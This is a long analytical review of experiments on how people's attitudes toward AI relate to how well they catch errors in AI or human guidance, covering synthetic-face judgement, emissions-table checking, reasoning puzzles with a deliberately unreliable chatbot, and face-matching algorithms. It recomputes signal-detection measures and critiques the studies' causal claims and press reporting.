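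Average meta-d' was 0.09 in the human-guidance group and 0.13 in the AI group, while average d' was 0.94 and 0.87. Confidence therefore captured only about 10% to 15% of the sensitivity in people's answers. Pearson and colleagues describe participants as having a good understanding of their capabilities, which is too generous given these figures. The uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that the AI label made people's confidence a better or worse guide to their accuracy. The main text does not relate confidence to attitude, so it does not show whether people at ease with AI were also more confident in their mistakes.

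### What d' and c measure here

To calculate d' and c, the researchers counted a hit when a participant classified a face correctly and the guidance was correct. They counted a false alarm when the participant classified a face incorrectly and the guidance was incorrect. In both cases the participant gave the same answer as the guidance. H is therefore the share of correct guidance that people followed, and F the share of incorrect guidance that they followed. For the whole sample, H is 30.3 ÷ 40, or 75.8%, and F is 17.3 ÷ 40, or 43.3%:

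d' = z(75.8%) − z(43.3%) = 0.70 + 0.17 = 0.87

c = −½ [z(75.8%) + z(43.3%)] = −½ (0.70 − 0.17) = −0.26

The same calculation for each group also comes close to the published values.

| Participants | d' recomputed | d' published | c recomputed | c published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| AI guidance | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Human guidance | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

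The published figures are slightly further from zero because they average each participant's own d' and c, and the function z stretches extreme shares.

Pearson and colleagues instead describe d' as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and the negative c as a tendency to answer "real". The two interpretations of d' barely differ, because half the guidance was wrong and none of it came with reasons, which made judging the guidance almost the same task as judging the faces. A person who judges 66% of faces correctly and leans toward neither answer has a d' of about 0.84 for telling real faces from synthetic ones, which is close to the value for telling correct guidance from incorrect guidance.

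If the researchers used the coding they describe, a negative c means that people leaned toward following the guidance, and it does not measure a preference for "real". Another of their results supports this reading. People who said they did not use the guidance had a c about 0.26 higher than people who always used it, and the researchers infer that relying less on guidance made people less likely to call faces real. That effect would be hard to explain, because the guidance labelled 40 faces real and 40 synthetic. If c measures readiness to follow guidance, the higher c is expected, because people who said they did not use the guidance would follow it less often.

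The researchers also found that people who were more inclined to trust others had a lower c, and suggested that trusting people assume by default that a face is real. The alternative reading is that trusting people were slightly more willing to take advice, but this is an inference from the published averages and the stated coding. Participants may also have preferred to answer "real", which could be tested by counting how often they did so. The team has made its data and code public, so other researchers can check.

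### Attitude and discriminability

The researchers used regression to predict each participant's d' from the two GAAIS subscales and the person's propensity to trust other people. Regression estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while the others in the model stay fixed. Each additional point on the negative subscale was associated with a d' that was 0.15 lower in the whole sample (standard error 0.05, p = 0.004) and 0.19 lower in the AI group (standard error 0.07, p = 0.008). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relationship. The whole-sample result remains persuasive after allowing for the six coefficients in the main analysis, one for each pairing of the three questionnaire scores with the two outcomes.

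The positive subscale had no significant effect, so the finding concerns a lack of wariness rather than enthusiasm, though most readers will take Pearson and colleagues' phrase "more positive attitudes" to mean enthusiasm. The negative subscale barely measures trust in the AI's accuracy, so the finding is not mainly about that either.

Enthusiasm may still make a difference. An effect can be too small or uncertain to reach significance without being zero, and the main text gives no coefficient for the positive subscale. The researchers also did not report whether the two subscales' coefficients differed reliably.

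The effect is modest. If c stays at the sample average, lowering d' by 0.15 reduces accuracy from about 66.3% to 63.6%, or 2.7 percentage points. The larger coefficient in the AI group corresponds to a reduction of about 3.4 percentage points. One point on the five-point scale therefore corresponds to a difference of two or three correct judgements out of 80 faces. Given the standard errors, the true loss per point could plausibly be from 1 to 4 percentage points in the whole sample and from 1 to 6 in the AI group. The negative subscale accounted for only about 3% of the variation in d' that the other two questionnaire scores left unexplained. In a later model, women's d' was about 0.17 higher than men's, which is similar to the difference for one point on the subscale.

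The link hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how much people said they had used the guidance (the coefficient was then −0.13). If people reported their use accurately, greater use of the guidance explains little of the link.

People with fewer worries about AI were worse at judging when to follow guidance. Neither subscale predicted c, so if c measures readiness to follow guidance, these people were not reliably more willing to follow it overall. At a constant c, a fall of 0.15 in d' means following about one fewer of 40 correct pieces of guidance and about one more of 40 incorrect pieces.

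This is evidence against a lower threshold, which would have changed only c, and against more frequent copying, which would have changed both c and d'. If the hypothetical person who copies one answer in five copied two in five instead, d' would fall by 0.15 and c would fall from −0.28 to −0.56. Individual values of c had a standard deviation of only about 0.35, so a shift that large for each point on the scale should have been obvious in a sample of 295. Less careful scrutiny and weaker skill at judging faces both fit the results better. However, if the researchers are right that c measures a preference for "real", it cannot help to decide between these possibilities.

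### Was the effect specific to AI guidance?

The claim that attitudes mattered only with AI guidance has weaker support than the link itself. The researchers ran the regression separately in each group and found a significant coefficient in the AI group but not in the human group. This does not show that the groups differ, because two nearly equal coefficients can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Showing a difference requires a direct test, usually with an interaction term that estimates how much the effect of attitude changes with the source of the guidance. The main text reports no such test and does not give the coefficient for the human group.

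The published coefficient for the whole sample, −0.15, should be close to an average of the two group coefficients, weighted by their precision. Since the coefficient in the AI group is −0.19, the one in the human group should be roughly −0.10. The difference between the groups is then about 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.10, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with that standard error, the experiment would need a true difference of about 0.29, which is more than the entire effect in the AI group. The data are therefore compatible both with an effect that occurs only with AI guidance and with the same effect in both groups.

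In their abstract, Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance "may be uniquely placed to engender biases in humans", because attitudes to AI predicted d' among people with AI guidance, whereas trust in humans did not predict it among people with human guidance. But the two questionnaires do not measure equivalent things. The researchers cut the trust questionnaire from 17 items to four because the full set did not measure a single trait. The remaining four ask how readily a person trusts others, including new acquaintances. Someone may be slow to trust strangers and still respect the combined opinion of 100 specialists. A fairer comparison would have measured attitudes toward experts in facial recognition.

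### Explanations for the link

People who are at ease with AI may examine faces less carefully when an AI has already given an answer. If so, attitude is the cause, as theories of complacency suggest. But the researchers did not change anyone's attitude, and at least three other explanations are possible.

Half the faces were synthetic, so the task itself was about AI. People who find AI sinister may have read more about fake images, or may look harder for signs of them. Either would help them judge the faces with any kind of guidance or none, so the link should appear in both groups. The estimate for the human group is too rough to rule this out. Replacing the faces with material unrelated to AI, such as X-rays or sums, would test this explanation.

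Performance on the task could also have influenced attitudes, because participants answered the questions about AI after they had judged 80 faces. Those who were good at the task may have noticed the supposed algorithm's many errors and come to think less of AI. People in the human group had no such experience, so this explanation, like the complacency explanation, predicts a link only in the AI group. A large effect of this kind seems unlikely, because a few minutes with one algorithm would have to change people's feelings about matters as remote as spying. If it did happen, the AI group should have scored lower on average on the GAAIS than the human group. Giving the questionnaire before the task, preferably days before, would rule it out.

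A third possibility is that some other characteristic affects both attitude and performance. Older participants and men had a lower d', and either group may also have viewed AI differently. Pearson and colleagues added age, gender and ethnicity to their final models, but the main text does not report whether attitude still predicted performance. Careful people may also think more about the risks of a technology and examine photographs more closely, but the experiment did not measure carefulness.

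### Guidance that was right half the time

Guidance that is right half the time gives no information about a question with two possible answers, so most people would have done best to ignore it. Participants could not know in advance how accurate the guidance would be, and they could reasonably expect an algorithm trained for the task, or a panel of 100 experts, to do better than chance.

This design makes mistakes easy to study, but it does not let participants benefit from trusting the guidance. Any influence the guidance had on people with above-chance skill could only lower their accuracy on average. If the guidance had been right 90% of the time, the participants who ignored it would have done worst. The researchers recognised this limit early. In their conference presentation of the experiment, *Examining the Effect of AI and Human Guidance on Human Decision Making*, Nightingale, Whordley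 and Dror (2024) called the results "promising" because people followed correct guidance more often than incorrect guidance, and said that further work should examine more accurate guidance, which people would find more trustworthy.

More accurate guidance would not necessarily favour the less worried participants, though. If they really followed slightly less of the correct guidance and slightly more of the incorrect guidance, they would do worse at every error rate. To benefit more than others from a better AI, they would have to follow its advice more readily, and attitude did not predict c in this experiment. Attitude may predict c when an AI proves helpful. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) in which people with favourable beliefs about an algorithm gained more from its help.

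The choice of faces also matters, because how much a person loses by trusting an AI depends on how well they would have done without it. The experiment's synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, an older image generator, and the researchers selected faces that most people could classify. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, an experiment with newer images made by ChatGPT, people recognised only 20% of the synthetic faces as synthetic and 62% of the real ones as real. Their average accuracy was 41%, which is worse than guessing. With faces like these, people would improve by copying guidance that was right half the time.

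### How the result was reported

Lancaster University told journalists that more positive attitudes toward AI "produced" a reduced ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, but only with AI guidance. "Produced" implies a cause, but the researchers measured attitudes without changing them, so this finding is correlational. They randomly assigned the source of the guidance, so they can draw causal conclusions about the source, but they found that it made no reliable difference to accuracy or d'. In the abstract, Pearson and colleagues write that people with more positive attitudes "showed" poorer discriminability, but in the results they use the causal word "yielded".

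The article *AI positive people may be more at risk of manipulation claims report*, in the trade publication Lab News, accurately describes positive attitudes as "coupled with" a reduced ability to discriminate. However, its headline introduces the idea of manipulation. Participants saw only one-line predictions, and the study did not examine attempts to manipulate anyone.

In the press release, Nightingale also warned that AI tools "may ultimately impair rather than elevate decision making". The experiment cannot show whether this is true of tools in actual use, because its guidance was no better than chance. It also had no group that worked unaided, so the researchers could not measure how much even this guidance had harmed people's decisions.

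## Checking and reasoning experiments in which sceptics caught more errors

In two larger experiments, neither of which used synthetic images, people with less favourable views of AI also caught more of its errors. In one, people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more of the figures and were probably also slightly worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. In the other, people solved puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who trusted AI followed the chatbot more, but it is unclear from the published results whether they were worse at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

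### Checking emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) had 2,784 people in the United States check ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted for a particular year and "scope". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions along its value chain. Participants marked each value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the values by hand, which let them decide where the errors would be.

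The researchers measured attitudes toward AI and automation with six questions a week before the task, so performance on the task could not have influenced the answers, whereas it could have in the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues. Of the 3,187 people who answered, 1,230 came back to check the tables. The researchers recruited another 1,554 people whose attitudes they did not know.

The researchers also randomly varied three features of the task. The first three values were either all correct or all incorrect. Some participants had to correct any value they marked as incorrect, while others only had to mark it. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables because the first three were part of the experimental treatment. Of the seven scored values, three were correct and four were incorrect.

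The errors were copied from mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. The 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues gives the share of people who caught each type of error.

| Planted error | Caught by |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A value from the wrong year | About 77% |
| A value from the wrong scope | About 77% |
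| A value that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

Every screen showed the rules, which required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage. More participants misjudged one correct value, the figure for BlackBerry, than missed the broken rule. Only 21% accepted it, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions. Two of the seven scored tables therefore tested understanding of emissions accounting more than care. Across all seven, participants judged about two-thirds of the values correctly.

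### Results by attitude

Beck and colleagues call accepting an incorrect value "undercorrection" (over-reliance) and rejecting a correct one "overcorrection" (under-reliance). They divided the survey respondents into quarters by attitude. The two less favourable quarters marked more values as incorrect, missed fewer errors and wrongly rejected more correct values. They were also more accurate overall.

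An earlier version of the study, a chapter of Beck's (2025) dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality*, splits respondents at the median attitude toward AI and gives the regression coefficients. People in the more favourable half had 38% higher odds of accepting an incorrect value and 12% higher odds of accepting a correct one. These estimates adjust for sex, ethnicity, age, time spent on the task and the three experimental features.

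People favourable to AI accepted more correct values and more incorrect ones, so part of the difference is a lower threshold for acceptance. But a lower threshold alone would have raised the odds of accepting each kind by roughly the same factor. The odds rose more for incorrect values, which suggests that favourable people were also worse at telling correct values from incorrect ones.

The table gives d' and c, calculated from the coefficients, for the model's reference group, which is Asian American women aged 18 to 34 who were in the fastest quarter of participants and had no bonus, no early errors and no need to type corrections. Another type of participant would have different acceptance rates, but the differences between the rows would be much the same.

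| Attitude toward AI | Correct values accepted | Incorrect values accepted | d' | c | Right when 4 in 7 are incorrect | Right when 1 in 10 is incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less favourable half | 63% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 66% | 63% |
| More favourable half | 65% | 39% | 0.68 | −0.06 | 63% | 65% |
| Unknown (no survey) | 63% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.00 | 63% | 63% |

Both d' (sensitivity) and c (the threshold for accepting a value) are a little over 0.1 lower in the more favourable half. The fall in d' explains most of the three-point loss of accuracy, because the lower threshold alone would have reduced accuracy by less than one point. The evidence for the fall in d' is moderate. The increase in the log-odds of acceptance is about 0.21 larger for incorrect values than for correct ones, with a standard error of about 0.09 if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

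The mix of tables favoured sceptics, because marking every value as incorrect would have been right 57% of the time, and accepting every value 43%. The last column shows how accurate people would be with a better AI if they still accepted the same share of correct values and the same share of incorrect ones. The more favourable half would then be more accurate, despite their lower d'. The two halves would be equally accurate if the AI erred about 27% of the time, so choosing sceptical reviewers for an AI that errs less often could reduce overall accuracy. It could still be the right choice if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

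The people with unknown attitudes had a threshold between those of the two halves, but their d' was as low as that of the more favourable half. This is unexpected, because they presumably included both sceptics and enthusiasts. Perhaps people who answer a survey and return a week later are slightly more careful than average, which would raise d' in both halves. Beck and colleagues point out that the people with unknown attitudes resemble the reviewers an employer would normally recruit, since few employers measure attitudes first.

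In their abstract, Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The regression table in the dissertation does not support this. In the model of accuracy, the coefficient is −0.12 for attitude, −0.35 for Black participants compared with Asian American ones, and 0.27 to 0.29 for the three slower quarters of participants compared with the fastest. The later version compares quarters of the attitude scale instead of halves, which could produce a larger difference, but it also reports reliable differences by ethnicity, age and time.

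The link between attitude and catching errors remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent on the task, so time does not appear to explain it. This counts against the simplest complacency explanation, that people favourable to AI rush, though they could still pay less attention over the same amount of time.

### What the experimental changes did

People marked fewer values as incorrect when they had to type in the right ones. Beck and colleagues emphasise that this extra work led people to accept more of the AI's errors, but it also led them to reject fewer correct values. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work (68%) than without it (66%), though the difference was not reliable in the regression. Applying the same conversion to the dissertation's coefficients gives a fall in c from 0.08 to −0.03 and a slight rise in d' from 0.80 to 0.88. The extra work therefore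 lowered the threshold for accepting a value with no sign of poorer discrimination, whereas attitude was associated with changes in both the threshold and discrimination.

Whether the AI's first three values were correct or incorrect had no reliable effect on how people judged the next seven. The task as described gave no feedback, so only participants who noticed the early errors could have learned from them. This may explain the lack of effect, which is surprising if people adjust their trust to a system's performance, as Lee and See's theory would suggest. The bonus did not improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that it may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that participants were already doing their best on a difficult task.

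Every participant saw a value from the supposed AI, so the experiment cannot show whether sceptics are simply better at reading emissions tables. Breaking down catch rates by attitude and type of error would help to explain their advantage. If sceptics caught more confused digits, that would suggest they check more carefully, since anyone can compare two numbers. If they did better only on the rule-based error, the reason could be better understanding or a habit of rejecting anything that looks doubtful.

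### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

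Participants with access to the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o built into the survey, could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The researchers chose at random which answer it would give.

In the first experiment, 121 people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Another 238 people had access to it, and they answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give incorrect ones. Accuracy was therefore 25 points higher with a correct chatbot than with none, and about 14 points lower with an incorrect one (rounded to 15 in the abstract). If the two kinds of question were equally common, people with the chatbot answered about 51% correctly overall, slightly more than the group without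 it, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% of the time if it was incorrect. These rates correspond to a d' of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14, which is a very low threshold for accepting the chatbot's answers. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people tended to reject the AI's answers, but those figures cover only cases in which the AI contradicted an answer the person had already given. Here people asked for help, probably most often on questions they found hard.

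Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for cases in which someone consults the chatbot and then gives its incorrect answer. Across the three experiments, people did this 73% of the time when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Shaw and Nave infer that these people adopted the answer with little scrutiny, but the figure overstates how often that happened. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are most likely to reach by themselves, and people without the chatbot were wrong 54% of the time. Some participants must have made the same mistake independently, or asked the chatbot only to confirm it.

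Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, with an average confidence of 77% compared with 65% for the group without it. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each question, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

### Did trusting people discriminate less well?

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and completed a questionnaire on need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking) and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems). The table shows how two results, pooled across the experiments, changed with an increase of one standard deviation in each measure. The first column of figures is for the gap in accuracy between questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong. The second is for the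 odds that people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong repeated its answer instead of finding the correct one.

| Measure | Change in the accuracy gap (odds ratio) | Change in the odds of repeating a wrong answer (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 2.81 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.69 | 0.37 |

People who trusted AI more were much more likely to repeat the chatbot's errors, while people who scored higher on ability or interest in thinking were less likely to. In the first experiment, correlations among the questionnaires and the test were all weak, between −0.19 and 0.18, so trust was not simply a sign of low ability or little interest in thinking.

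Neither column measures discriminability (d'), however. If trust only lowered people's threshold for accepting the chatbot's answers, they would do better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so the accuracy gap in the first column would widen with no change in d'. The second column covers only incorrect answers, so a lower threshold would affect it too.

The individual experiments do not settle whether people who trusted the chatbot less were better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. In the first, higher trust went with lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (a coefficient of −1.03). Shaw and Nave estimated this in a model with an interaction between trust and the chatbot's accuracy, so the coefficient may describe how trust changed the gap in accuracy between questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong, rather than how it changed accuracy on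 the latter alone. In the second, higher trust predicted following the chatbot in general (0.92), but they give no separate estimates for correct and incorrect answers. Their main text reports neither a d' for each level of trust nor the effect of trust on overall accuracy.

Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments provide an indirect clue, because they compared people who consulted the chatbot at least twice with people who did so once or never. In the second experiment, frequent users had an average trust score of 4.44, compared with 3.45 for the others, but the two groups had almost identical fluid intelligence. The last column averages the two figures for frequent users, assuming the chatbot was right half the time.

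| Condition | Rare users, all questions | Frequent users, chatbot right | Frequent users, chatbot wrong | Frequent users, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 51.5% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 50.2% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 34.0% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 41.7% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 44.7% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 52.0% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.6% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 62.7% |

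Frequent users' accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, but overall they did about as well as rare users or better. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, frequent users with no time limit would have answered about 74% of questions correctly, compared with 51.5% for rare users. This pattern fits greater reliance on the chatbot better than a serious loss of judgement. The evidence is only suggestive, because people chose how often to use the chatbot and trust differed within both groups.

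### Incentives with feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would catch more errors if accuracy mattered to them and they could see their mistakes. Some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The others received neither incentives nor feedback.

Participants with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's incorrect answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted more of its correct answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were not simply more suspicious of everything it wrote. In signal detection terms, discriminability (d') was about 1.22, compared with 0.31 in the control group, while the response criterion (c) differed less, at about −0.81 compared with −1.00. Incentives and feedback therefore mainly improved participants'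 ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, although participants still accepted more than half of the incorrect ones.

The improvement may have come mostly from better puzzle-solving rather than from a change in how people treated the chatbot. Each participant also answered one question without the chatbot, and accuracy on that question was 64.2% for those given incentives and feedback and 42.4% for those given neither. People who can solve more puzzles themselves will notice more wrong answers, whatever the source. Feedback may also have taught participants that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle is usually wrong.

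Shaw and Nave introduced incentives and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of them helped. The bonus in the emissions experiment, which came without feedback on each answer, had no such effect. Feedback is therefore a plausible explanation, but the emissions bonus went only to the top tenth of participants, whereas Shaw and Nave paid for every correct answer. Extra effort could also achieve less in the emissions task, because motivation cannot make up for not knowing emissions accounting.

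### An earlier study of code security

A study earlier than both experiments also linked low trust to better work with AI. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks, with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Among them, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

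Programmers can ask again, edit the assistant's output or write the code themselves, so this study has no simple equivalent of accepting or rejecting an output. Less trusting participants may have noticed more of the assistant's flaws, or they may have obtained better code by rewording their requests. Experienced programmers might also both trust an assistant less and write safer code because they know more about security. Codex is several generations old, so the study is better evidence of a longstanding pattern than of how often today's assistants introduce vulnerabilities.

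### What a correlation inside an experiment can show

Shaw and Nave randomly assigned when the chatbot would be wrong, so they could show that its errors caused people to answer more questions incorrectly. They did not randomly assign trust. The chatbot's answers had a larger effect on people who reported high trust, but this does not show that lowering their trust would protect them. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned the bonus and the extra typing, but they did not assign attitude either.

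The emissions experiment is the stronger of the two on this point because its attitude questionnaire came before the task. Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so people who had noticed the chatbot's errors may have reported less trust for that reason. Some participants in their third experiment had also received feedback that would have exposed the chatbot's mistakes. Beck and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring attitudes a week earlier, but previous experience with AI could still have shaped those attitudes. A person who has often caught AI tools making mistakes may be both more sceptical and more practised at finding them.

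Both experiments, like the one by Pearson and colleagues, also included far more errors than most people would tolerate in a tool they had chosen, which favours people who reject more outputs. The emissions experiment still provides evidence about discriminability, because it recorded both kinds of mistake and found a difference larger than a lower threshold for rejecting outputs alone would explain. Its results were in the same direction as those of Pearson and colleagues, with a different task and questionnaire.

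Neither experiment shows that people favourable to AI would judge as well as sceptics without it. Shaw and Nave could test this with the 121 people who worked on the puzzles without AI in their first experiment. If the more trusting people in that group also solved fewer puzzles, weaker reasoning would explain some of the errors that trusting people accept from the chatbot. If they solved as many as the others, the difference would have to come from how trusting people use the chatbot, or from how its errors affect the trust people report afterwards.

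## Experiments in which favourable attitudes helped or made no difference

Sceptics caught more errors in the three main experiments described so far, but in each the AI was wrong about half the time. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), a facial recognition system was right 95% of the time, and people who trusted it gained more accuracy from its help but also accepted more of its errors. In several other experiments, people's views of AI had little or no detectable connection with how far they followed it. Most of this work is older than the 2026 experiments in which sceptics did better.

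### A recognition system that was usually right

Participants compared two photographs of unfamiliar faces and decided whether they showed the same person. People typically get 10% to 30% of such pairs wrong. The 160 participants in the main experiment judged 40 pairs alone, then another 40 while seeing an algorithm's answer, "same" or "different". The algorithm was real and made two mistakes on the 80 pairs. The researchers added two more, on pairs where the algorithm had come close to a mistake, so that each set of 40 contained two errors.

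The researchers told participants that the system would be right 95% of the time, and excluded anyone who could not identify that figure afterwards. They also showed participants three examples and said which one the system had got wrong. After that, participants received no feedback.

Between the two halves, participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they trusted the system to judge face pairs accurately and how confident they were in their own ability. Their relative trust (trust minus self-confidence) averaged 1.6 points in the system's favour. When asked whether they trusted the system to help them, 130 said they did and 30 said they did not. They answered before using the system, so its performance could not have shaped their answers, except through the three examples.

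With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. The median gain was 10 percentage points among people who trusted the system and 6.25 among those who did not. Relative trust also predicted how much of the possible improvement a person made (correlation 0.32). Trust alone correlated more weakly with this measure (0.18). Self-confidence correlated with it about as strongly as trust did, but negatively (−0.17), so people who were less sure of their own ability tended to make more of the possible improvement.

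Gains can be misleading because people who start with low scores have more room to improve. But trusting participants were not noticeably worse at matching faces without help, since trust hardly correlated with accuracy in the unaided half (0.08). Trust did correlate with accuracy in the aided half (0.25). Pearson and colleagues could not make this check because nobody in their experiment worked unaided.

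Carragher and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from 101 people who had used a system that was 97.6% accurate. Those who said they would choose a computer as their next partner had gained 12.9 percentage points from the system's help, compared with 5.6 for those who would choose a person. However, participants answered after the task, so some may have preferred the computer because it had visibly helped them.

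### What happened on the system's errors

Working alone, people who trusted the system and people who did not were equally accurate on the pairs that the researchers chose for the system's errors, getting about 78% right. When the system's wrong answer was on the screen, people who trusted the system caught an average of 1.06 of the two errors, and people who did not caught 1.33. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.044) and comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned.

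The published averages and test statistics also imply roughly how often each group accepted the system's correct answers. The table uses these figures to estimate discriminability (d') and the acceptance threshold (c). Its last two columns show each group's accuracy in the experiment and what it would be with a system that was wrong half the time, if people still accepted the same shares of correct and incorrect answers.

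| Participants | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d' | c | Right when 5% are incorrect | Right when 50% are incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system (130) | 94% | 47% | 1.61 | −0.73 | 92% | 73% |
| Did not trust it (30) | 91% | 34% | 1.75 | −0.45 | 90% | 79% |

The groups differed more clearly in their threshold for accepting answers. People who trusted the system accepted more of its answers, both correct and incorrect, and because the system made so few errors, this made them more accurate. The gap of 0.14 in d' could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 0.2. But it is about as large as the fall in d' that Pearson and colleagues found for each point on their attitude scale, so the experiment is not evidence against a loss of that size.

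At these acceptance rates, the two groups would be equally accurate if the system erred about 18% of the time, and people who distrusted it would be more accurate if it erred more often. Results from the same participants could therefore have suggested that trust helps or that it harms, depending on how many errors the researchers chose to include.

Both groups would have been more accurate, at 95%, if they had copied every answer. Participants seemed to expect to fall short of that. Just after hearing that the system would be right 95% of the time, they predicted on average that they would be right 81.5% of the time with its help.

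Some participants did better than they would have by copying the system's answers. Of the 160 participants, 74 matched or beat the system's accuracy, and 15 of those judged all 40 pairs correctly, catching both of the system's errors and accepting all its other answers. Some of these perfect scores must be due to luck, since there were only two errors to catch. The 74 had also been more accurate without the system (85.7%, compared with 79.2% for the rest). Carragher and colleagues suggest that the best results require both skill and trust, because a skilled person who distrusts an accurate system will overturn its correct answers.

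### A system that made no errors

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, made the task more like a real border check, where few travellers carry someone else's passport. Only 16 of their 160 pairs showed two different people, and the ethnic mix of the faces matched London's. The researchers told participants that about 10% of pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system made no mistakes on these pairs, so participants could have got a perfect score by copying every answer, but none of them did get a perfect score.

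In two of the three experiments, participants judged each pair on their own and then again with the algorithm's help. The 54 people in Experiment 1a saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the boundary between a mismatch and a match. The 56 people in Experiment 1b saw only the verdict. Both kinds of help improved people's ability to tell matches from mismatches by almost the same amount. But people who saw only the verdict leaned further toward answering "match", so they missed more impostors. They also shifted their confidence about as much on pairs that were difficult for the algorithm as on pairs that were easy for it. People who saw the scores shifted their confidence less when a score was close to the boundary.

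Experiment 2 tested whether people overrule such a system because their judgements of how similar faces look differ from an algorithm's scores. Another 111 people, who heard nothing about a recognition system, rated how similar the faces in each pair looked. For matching pairs, their ratings correlated only moderately with the algorithm's scores (0.54). People may therefore reject a correct answer because the two photographs look like different people to them, whatever they think of AI.

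Mueller and colleagues measured trust only in Experiment 1b, after the task, with ten questions adapted from research on public views of police use of AI. Trust scores did not predict performance. Their correlation was −0.13 with accuracy when working alone, −0.08 with accuracy when aided, and −0.04 with the share of possible improvement that a person made. They were also nearly unrelated to people's estimates of this system's accuracy (0.08).

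Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy did correlate with their own accuracy with its help (0.38), which suggests that beliefs about the system in use matter more than general trust. But this could also be because people who are good at matching faces agree with an accurate system more often, and so may rate it as more accurate. Consistent with this, the estimates correlated almost as strongly with participants' accuracy without the system (0.33).

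This result is weaker evidence against the main hypothesis than it looks. The system made no errors, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance or how well people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It tested only whether trusting people rejected fewer correct answers. With 56 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.04 runs from about −0.30 to 0.22. This excludes a link as strong as the 0.32 that Carragher and colleagues found for relative trust, but not a weaker one in either direction.

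### Labels from a computer and from a person

Distrusting a source does not always reduce its influence. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) analysed responses from 343 volunteers who had judged 12 pairs of faces on paper in 2019. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or a human. The researchers had made up the labels. They used two versions of the form so that each pair was labelled "same person" for half of this group and "different people" for the other half, so half the labels were wrong overall.

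Before the task, volunteers said whether they trusted the source of their labels to identify people. About the same share trusted the computer (56%) and other humans (53%), but 18% distrusted humans and 8% distrusted the computer. Labels from the two sources had similar effects. When two photographs showed different people, a "same person" label made volunteers 8.7 percentage points more likely to call them the same person if it came from the computer, and 8.3 points if it came from a human. When the photographs showed the same person, the effects were 5.8 points for the computer and 5.2 for a human.

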